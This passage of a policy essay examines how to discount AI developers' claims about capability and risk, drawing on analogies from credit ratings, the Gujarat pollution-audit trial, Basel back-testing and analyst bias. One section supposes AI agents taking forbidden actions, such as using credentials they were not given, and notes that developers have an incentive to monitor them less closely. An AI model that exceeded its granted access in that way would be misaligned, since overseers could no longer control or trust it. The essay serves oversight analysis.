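Another part of the law made rating agencies liable as experts if a bond's registration statement quoted their rating. The agencies immediately refused permission to quote them, which unexpectedly threatened to halt sales of securities backed by car loans, because SEC rules required the rating to appear. Within days the SEC's staff let Ford's finance company leave the rating out, and they later extended the exemption indefinitely. Outside reviewers of AI might react similarly. A nonprofit with a few dozen employees could not afford to be liable for a catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit might stop it from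 publishing.

SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It bars the largest developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. Only the state attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A 5% higher share price in November would have brought Anthropic an extra $4 billion, which equals 4,000 such penalties.

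Securities law is a much larger threat. Investors who bought shares in a public offering can recover losses caused by a material misstatement in the registration statement, without proving that the company intended to deceive them. If the shares fell 10%, the loss on the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised would be about $8 billion. Once a company is listed, a "safe harbor" covers most of its forecasts as long as it attaches meaningful cautions, but this doesn't apply to an initial public offering. Anthropic therefore had more reason to be careful in its filing than it will have in next year's presentations to investors.

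Both laws protect vague language, because a claim like "the risk is low" is rarely specific enough to be false, unlike "AI wrote 90% of our code." Liability also gives developers a reason to list every danger they can think of, as with the warnings in Anthropic's filing. But developers subject to SB 53 can't stay silent, because the law requires them to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model.

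### Who chooses the auditor

A more radical reform would stop companies from choosing who examines them. Mathis and colleagues' platform-pays proposal was one version. In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for another, in which a board would have assigned a rating agency to each new structured product. The final Dodd-Frank Act replaced this plan with a study, and no such system followed. The best evidence on the possible effects of assigning examiners comes from outside finance.

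In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. The state certified auditors and could strike them off for false reports, and an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years running. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomized trial with the state regulator that moved about half of 473 factories to a different system (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

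For those factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund. The fee was 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the roughly 40,000 that a proper audit cost. Other factories paid about 24,000 on average, which suggests their auditors often skipped some measurements. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without notice, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the researchers paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

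Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors put 73% of readings just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, while the engineers found 19% in that range. Companies' reported profits cluster in a similar way just above zero, but in Gujarat a second measurement showed how much of the cluster was false.

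Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a factory within the limit. The reforms cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more honestly at the factories where the researchers had assigned them, so the improvement did not depend on finding better auditors. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest sites, which faced the harshest penalties. About a tenth of the factories had lost their water or electricity in the year before the trial, so factories had good reason to care what an honest auditor would report.

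The trial tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment contributed on its own. Duflo and colleagues think each part needed the others. If factories could still choose their auditors, one with a reputation for leniency would keep getting hired despite the repeat measurements. If the fee were too low, an assigned auditor would still have to skip the audit work. Some false reporting continued even with every change in place.

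### Proposals for AI verifiers

Several American proposals would create licensed private bodies, called independent verification organizations, to examine AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire one. The organization would audit how the developer manages risk and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a voluntary pilot that lets a state department approve up to five verifiers. A verifier's certificate would help a company in court without fully shielding it.

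AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under these plans, developers would typically select and pay their verifiers. It proposes mandatory liability insurance, so that whoever judges the risk would lose money by underestimating it.

| Arrangement | How the examiner is chosen | Who pays | What a bad result can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat trial | At random | A central fund | Fines, closure, loss of power or water |
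| FRONTIER Act | The developer picks a licensed body | The developer | A report to federal overseers |
| Connecticut pilot | The company picks an approved body | The company | No certificate to show in court |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | Licensed evaluators, with safeguards against shopping | A pooled fund | The government could block a model |
| OpenAI's 2026 blueprint | The developer picks | The developer | Government advice |
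| Mandatory insurance | The developer picks an insurer | The developer, through premiums | A higher premium or no cover |

Fathom, the nonprofit behind much of the licensing model, compares several of these plans in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. It calls OpenAI's blueprint the weakest on independence because the developer would hire its own auditor, without government licensing or rules on conflicts of interest. Fathom defends its own plan by arguing that the government would set the safety outcomes and could license only verifiers that meet its standards. The verifiers would also test AI models with their own methods and not just check paperwork. Fathom concedes that competition between verifiers suits voluntary certification better than mandatory oversight of catastrophic risks.

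The evidence from Gujarat weakens this defense. The auditors were licensed by the state, worked with clear limits and had plenty of competitors, but they still falsified more than a quarter of their readings. The regulator seldom checked their work, however, so the trial doesn't show that licensing would fail if the government often repeated the verifiers' tests.

Supporters also use comparisons that favor the critics more than the supporters realize. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom article in the Washington Examiner, likens verification to an independent crash test. In the United States, the organizations that publish crash ratings usually buy cars from ordinary dealers, and manufacturers don't choose their tester. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) points out that public companies can't decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. But those companies do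 hire and pay their auditors, which is the arrangement in dispute.

Insurance would improve the examiner's incentives. LawAI, a legal research institute, gives the example of fire insurance. A homeowner ignores the danger a fire poses to the neighbors, but an insurer that covers the whole street has a reason to care about the danger to every house.

An insurer, however, cares about losses only up to the policy limit. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage and the policy covers $10 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the insurer's expected loss is only $10 million, so it would pay for about 1% of the precautions that the danger justifies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* adds that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took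 about twenty years to mature and never developed a way to check such things. Insurers would therefore need their own verifiers, but they would at least want accurate ones.

Assigning auditors at random would be harder for AI developers than for factories. Gujarat had several dozen audit firms that could take the same standard measurements. Only a few organizations can assess a frontier model, and an examiner needs time to learn how each company works. A public body could still choose among those few and pay them from a levy on developers. It would also have to give the examiner a legal right of access, because METR's current access depends on each developer's consent.

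### Penalties that follow the record

Some banking rules automatically penalize inaccurate forecasts. The Basel Committee, which writes international rules for banks, introduced back-testing in 1996 for banks that measure their own trading risk. Each day, a bank must state a loss that it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Supervisors count the days over a 250-day period when the bank loses more than it stated. A bank with accurate forecasts should average 2.5 such days, and up to four carry no penalty. The bank's capital requirement rises with each day from the fifth onward, and at ten it is a third higher than it would be without a penalty.

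The test is simple but not very powerful. Even if a bank's forecasts are perfect, there is about an 11% chance that its losses will exceed them at least five times in a year. A bank whose losses exceed its forecasts twice as often as they should has a 44% chance of escaping any penalty. Supervisors can tolerate this because they get a new result every trading day.

In calm markets, banks did not understate these risks. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008) examined 7,354 trading days at Canada's largest banks and found only two losses beyond the forecast, when accurate forecasts would have produced about 74. But *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) reports that when a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded its own forecasts more often in the following quarter. Underreporting was worst when the whole financial system was in trouble. A bank that is short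 of capital today may accept a penalty next year for understating its risk, just as an impatient rating agency may sacrifice its reputation.

Loans default too rarely for daily back-testing, so the Basel rules also limit how much a bank can gain from its own estimates. A floor agreed in 2017 and still being phased in prevents a bank's total capital requirement from falling below 72.5% of what the regulators' standard formula gives. If the formula requires €100 million and the bank's own models imply €50 million, the bank must hold €72.5 million. Lowering its estimate from €70 million to €50 million would save it nothing. But a bank whose loans really are that safe must also hold the extra capital, and it has less reason to measure their risk carefully.

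A floor for AI would require certain safeguards on every model above some level of size or general ability, however dangerous the developer judged it to be. Anthropic did something similar voluntarily in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before determining that the model needed them. Someone also has to check that the safeguards are switched on, as the contractors' platforms later showed.

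US insurance regulators recently adopted a process for challenging individual bond ratings. Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne (2026) explain in *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims* that NAIC staff can flag a bond whose rating seems unreasonable and request information from the insurers that hold it. The staff then make their own assessment. If it differs from the rating by at least three notches, they can ask a group of state regulators to stop insurers from using the rating. The insurer and the rating agency can each make their case first, and the insurer can appeal.

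The regulators expect to use this power only in the most egregious cases, and it is too new to have a record. Its main weakness is that it allows a large gap between an agency's rating and the regulators' own. In the NAIC's disputed comparison of private letter ratings with its own grades, the average difference was 2.74 notches, so many of those ratings would not have met the test. An agency could inflate every rating by two notches and never meet it. Insurers also have some room to shop for ratings, because if the regulators reject one agency's rating of a bond, the insurer may be able to use another agency's.

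### Outcome data for AI

An AI equivalent of the three-notch rule needs a scale that developers and outside reviewers share. A notch has meaning because rating agencies have published default rates for each grade over many decades. Nobody knows how much riskier "low" is than "very low" in a risk report, so a reviewer can't show that a developer's rating is off by three steps. Developers would have to attach numbers, or at least ranges, to those words.

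Back-testing also needs outcomes that occur often. Suppose a developer predicts that its agents will take a forbidden action, such as using credentials they were not given, once in a million tasks. If the agents carry out ten million tasks a month, the developer should expect ten such actions. If the prediction is right, the chance of seeing twenty or more in a month is only about 0.3%, so one bad month could reveal that the developer had seriously understated the rate. Developers could also forecast how long a skilled attacker will need to get past a safeguard, or how an outside tester will score the next model.

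An incident is counted only if the developer's own monitoring detects it, so a developer that faced a penalty for each forbidden action would have a reason to monitor less closely. A bank can't reduce its count of trading losses this way, because stock exchanges and accounting rules establish them. An outside reviewer could test the monitoring by inserting staged violations into the records at random and seeing how many the developer reported. If it reported 60 out of 100, the true number of incidents would probably be well above the published one, provided that the staged violations were about as easy to spot as real ones.

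Even a good record on such forecasts would be little evidence that a developer can forecast catastrophes. Canadian banks had passed their back-tests easily for years, but the tests measured only how often losses exceeded the forecast, not how large those losses were. A developer might likewise predict minor violations very accurately but be badly wrong about the chance of a disaster.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and the office must publish anonymized summaries each year from 2027. The law defines these incidents narrowly, so there will probably be few of them. The summaries also won't include the developers' names or the number of tasks their models performed, and comparing a company's forecasts with its record requires both.

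## How much to discount a developer's claim

A reader who can't change a developer's incentives can still correct for them. Investors have long had to do this with analysts, and Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, measured how well investors did so.

Between 1993 and 2002, fewer than 5% of analysts' recommendations were to sell. On a five-step scale from "strong sell" to "strong buy", affiliated analysts were about a quarter of a step more favorable than other analysts. Malmendier and Shanthikumar treated New York Stock Exchange trades under $20,000 as coming from individuals and trades over $50,000 as coming from institutions.

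Large traders bought after a "strong buy", did nothing unusual after a "buy", and sold after a "hold". In effect, they moved every recommendation down one step. They discounted favorable recommendations further when the analyst was affiliated. Small traders bought after a "buy", did nothing unusual after a "hold", and reacted to favorable recommendations the same way whether or not the analyst was affiliated.

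A portfolio that took affiliated analysts' recommendations literally earned 17.8% less over the following year than expected from the market's movements. The shortfall was 4.5% with unaffiliated analysts. Buying only after a "strong buy" and selling after anything lower would have cut the affiliated shortfall to 3.9%.

Small investors may not have known which analysts were affiliated. But they could easily see that nearly all recommendations were favorable, so they had reason to discount analysts in general. They also showed no special interest in brokers that never underwrote securities, even though those brokers' independence was easy to check.

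Large investors may have had more than a good rule of thumb for discounting analysts' recommendations. *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?* (Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu, 2024) cites research showing that analysts give useful information to fund managers they know personally. A manager who has heard an analyst's real opinion doesn't need to correct the published one. Most people who read an AI developer's claims have no such contact, so they need a method for deciding how much to discount them.

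### When subtraction works

Subtracting the average bias from a reported figure, r, is enough only if the bias stays about the same. If it varies from one claim to the next, the reader should also give the claim less weight:

best estimate = m + k(r − b − m), where k = s²/(s² + v²)

Here m is what the reader would have expected without the claim, and s is how far the truth typically lies from m. The average bias is b, and v is how much the bias varies. (The formula assumes that both follow a normal distribution and are independent of each other.)

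Suppose an analyst whose forecasts are two points too high on average predicts 12% growth. Without the forecast, the reader would have expected 6%, give or take two points. If the analyst's bias never varies, k is 1 and the best estimate is 10%. If it typically varies by two points, k is one half and the best estimate is 8%. These numbers are invented, as are those in the examples below unless the text gives a source.

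Giving a claim less weight is different from subtracting more from it. If the analyst had forecast 5%, a reader sure of the two-point bias would estimate 3%, but a reader unsure of it would estimate 4.5%.

A speaker who expects a discount may also exaggerate more. In the earlier formula, B/c, subtracting a fixed amount leaves the bias the same because it doesn't change B, the gain from each extra unit of optimism. But a developer that needs customers to believe a particular number has to add back whatever they subtract. If its competitor's model is known to score 80 and customers take three points off every developer's own figures, it has to publish 83 to look equal. Customers would read an honest developer's true score of 80 as 77.

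The advisers in the coin-jar experiment overstated three times as much once they knew that readers had been warned. A discount based on claims made when readers were more trusting may therefore be too small.

### Scores chosen from several attempts

Suppose a developer tests ten variants of a model and publishes the best score, 80%. Luck moves each score with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten results is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, which is 1.5 points here, so the reader should discount the score to about 78.5%.

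This assumes that the variants are equally good. If they differ, the winner is probably better as well as luckier, and the reader should subtract less. With n the typical luck and t the typical true difference, the expected luck in the best of ten scores is

1.54 × n²/√(n² + t²)

If both are one point, the deduction falls to about 1.1 points. If the variants differ by two points, it falls to 0.7.

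The size of the deduction depends more on the amount of luck in the score than on the number of variants tested. For equally good variants, testing 50 instead of ten raises the deduction only from 1.5 points to 2.25, but having three points of luck instead of one with ten variants would triple it to about 4.6. A reader who could ask the developer only one question should therefore ask how much the score changes when someone repeats the test.

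Developers rarely publish either number. Without them, a reader could subtract the average gap between developers' scores and independent ones, which was 5.0 points in the largest comparison. That gap already includes the effect of choosing the best result, so subtracting another 1.5 points for that effect would count it twice. If someone independent has rerun the same test under conditions that customers can reproduce, the reader can use that result without a correction.

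### Forecasts with a date

The natural way to correct a forecast that gives a date is to use the speaker's own record. If an executive's six-month forecasts have typically taken nine months to come true, a reader should take "twelve months" to mean eighteen.

The eighteen-month estimate needs a range. Suppose the executive has forecast six months for each of five earlier projects, and they took 6, 8, 9, 10 and 13 months. That is between 1.0 and 2.2 times as long as forecast, and typically 1.5 times. The standard method for predicting one more case from a small sample, applied to the logarithms of these ratios, gives an 80% chance that the project forecast to take twelve months will take between 11 and 29, so the executive could easily be right about the date or more than a year late.

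A shorter record gives a wider range, even if the past forecasts look consistent. With only two past forecasts, which took eight and ten months, the same method gives a range of 10 to 32 months, and with only one it can't give a range.

Forecasts that haven't come true yet also belong in the record. If a six-month forecast is still unmet after twenty months, its ratio of actual to forecast time is at least 3.3. Someone who left out such forecasts until they came true would be averaging only the faster successes.

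Developers' records are too short to show how much to discount their claims. The six famous forecasts scored earlier came from several speakers, and a single ratio for Amodei's forecasts would mix claims about his own company with claims about the whole industry. Until developers have longer records, a reader can reasonably widen the range of dates around a forecast but has little basis for moving its center. The range should include earlier dates as well as later ones, because independent forecasters expected AI to succeed at the Mathematical Olympiad much later than it did.

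### Claims that the risk is low

There is no track record for catastrophes that haven't happened, so a reader can instead ask how often the developer would report a low risk if the risk were high.

Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 pose a high risk. The developer reports "low" for 95% of the safe models, which is 855, and for 60% of the dangerous ones, which is 60. It therefore issues 915 "low" reports, and 60 of them are wrong:

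P(high risk, given "low") = 60/(60 + 855) = 6.6%

Before reading the developer's report, the reader put the probability of high risk at 10%. The report lowers it only to 6.6%, because the developer would probably have written the same thing about a dangerous model. If a stricter reviewer reported "low" for only 20% of dangerous models, its "low" would reduce the probability further. Out of 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous, the reviewer would report "low" for 20 dangerous models and 855 safe ones, so the probability would fall to 20/875, or 2.3%.

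Nobody has measured these percentages for AI developers, but the Gujarat pollution trial lets us calculate them for factory auditors. For airborne particles, the factories' own auditors reported 7% of factories over the limit, while the engineers found 59%. Even if every factory the auditors reported was over the limit, they had passed 52 out of every 59 offenders, or 88%. A clean audit lowered the chance that a factory was over the limit only from 59% to 56%. If the reforms' 80% cut in false reports also held for this pollutant, the auditors then passed about 18% of offenders, close to the stricter reviewer's 20%.

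Someone could estimate the figure for AI by giving a developer's testers some models with planted faults and counting how many they approve. The result would cover only the kinds of fault people had thought to plant. The 60% also has to include honest mistakes, such as a flaw in the argument that nobody noticed, so adding the separate adjustment for a flawed argument would count those flaws twice.

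If the developer and the strict reviewer both report "low" and their mistakes are independent, the probability of high risk falls to 1.5%. If the reviewer merely repeats the developer's conclusion, the probability stays at 6.6%. If the review is based only on the developer's written argument, the probability is likely in between.

Because a developer will report "low" about most models, the wording around that conclusion may be more informative. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low in August, but was less confident than before and reported "early signs of potential acceleration". Suppose a developer still reports "low" for 60% of dangerous models and 95% of safe ones, but hedges it for 30% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. A plain "low" then reduces the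 probability of high risk from 10% to 4%, but a hedged one raises it to 14%.

### When a claim against interest is believable

The same developer reports "high" for 40 of the 100 dangerous models and for 45 of the 900 safe ones. A report of high risk therefore raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to 40/85, or 47%. A report of low risk changes the estimate far less.

To decide how much extra weight to give a claim against interest, readers need to know how much a false alarm would hurt the developer. If it would hurt so much that the developer raised false alarms for only 1% of safe models, a "high" rating from the developer would raise the probability that a model is dangerous to 82%. But if sounding dangerous attracted investors, and the developer raised false alarms for 30% of safe models, the same rating would raise the probability to only 13%.

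On November 10, 2026, Elon Musk wrote that Grok 4.8, which his company had not yet released, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which he called "a masterpiece". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that he also predicted Grok 5 could overtake Opus 5.5 within months.

Musk's praise for a competitor's model over his own was less against his interest than it looks, because Anthropic is also his customer. *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing capacity from Musk's company SpaceX, which develops Grok. *Elon Musk dobla las manos y confirma que usará la IA* (Miranda, 2026) reports that Musk had also confirmed in October that Grok Bot would use Opus 5.5, so praising the model helped to advertise something he was selling. He also had little to lose by conceding,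 because independent testers would have compared the two models soon after Grok 4.8 came out.

The customer relationship doesn't fully explain Musk's comparison of the two models, because he has criticized Anthropic's chatbot in public despite the contract. The comparison is probably accurate, since he had access to Grok 4.8 and would not want to make it sound worse than it was. His prediction about Grok 5 is less credible because it serves his interest, and it should get the same treatment as any other forecast that gives a date.

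No single discount fits Musk's comparisons between models. In July he said "I was clearly wrong" about Anthropic's lead (Zimmermann, 2026, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*). In August he called Grok 4.6 "objectively #1" (Terzo, 2026, *SpaceX Just Unveiled Grok 4.6. Musk Calls it "Objectively #1" In AI*). Discounting both statements equally would have made the July one less accurate.

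### A personal estimate of extinction

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which works on making AI systems follow human goals. In September 2026, after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned in protest, Hubinger wrote that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. He considered the risk from existing models low.

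A company about to sell shares would not normally want a senior employee to write this. But *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) reports that investors barely reacted. Mandeep Singh, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, told Peck that extinction risk might even help AI companies, because governments and businesses would have to buy AI to defend themselves. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, said some people feared such talk would lead the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute the value of existing shares.

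Hubinger's statements don't all deserve the same weight. The 10% figure may have harmed Anthropic little or even helped it. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that such numbers rest on no data or model and that journalists mistake them for expert measurements. Gold is right that the figure is a personal judgment, but readers can still learn from it how worried a well-placed insider is. They have much less reason to settle on 10% over 3% or 30%.

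Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan is more valuable because it concerns his own field, where he knows more than almost anyone outside the company. It also doesn't make the product sound more powerful, and critics can quote it when they ask for regulation. His opinion that current models pose a low risk suits his employer, so it needs the same discount as the company's own risk reports.

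Coxon lost his job over his warning, so it is hard to dismiss as advertising. The sacrifice is good evidence that he believes what he wrote, but not that he is right. He spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, so his account of what colleagues say in private is more useful than his forecast for the end of the decade.

### The cost of discounting too much

A reader who subtracts more than twice the true bias ends up further from the truth than one who subtracts nothing, because the remaining error is the difference between the bias and the amount subtracted. In Epoch AI's retest of science scores, the developers' own figures were about 1.1 points too high on average. Subtracting the five-point average gap would have left them about 3.9 points too low.

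Analysts' recommendations were biased but still informative. Malmendier and Shanthikumar concluded that investors should read the recommendations as less favorable than stated but could still learn from their order. A "strong buy" was better news than a "buy", even from an affiliated analyst, and an investor who ignored both would have missed this difference.

Evidence also partly supported Musk's boast about Grok 4.6. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026) reports that eight days after the boast, the model shared first place on an independent index of how well models use tools and complete multi-step tasks. Grok 4.6 and Claude Opus 5 both scored 59, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Sharing first place on one index doesn't make a model "objectively #1", but someone who assumed from Musk's missed forecasts that Grok was far behind would have been more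 wrong than someone who believed the boast.

Readers who worry about catastrophe would do better to keep their estimate of the risk accurate and apply their caution when they decide what to do than to ignore every reassuring claim. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and would prevent a $20 million loss if the risk is high. It is worth buying whenever the probability of high risk is above 5%. That probability is still 6.6% after the developer rates the risk "low", so the safeguard is worth buying, but it is 2.3% after the strict reviewer gives the same rating, so the money is better spent elsewhere. If customers and governments demanded the safeguard in both cases, the developer would gain nothing by paying for the stricter review.
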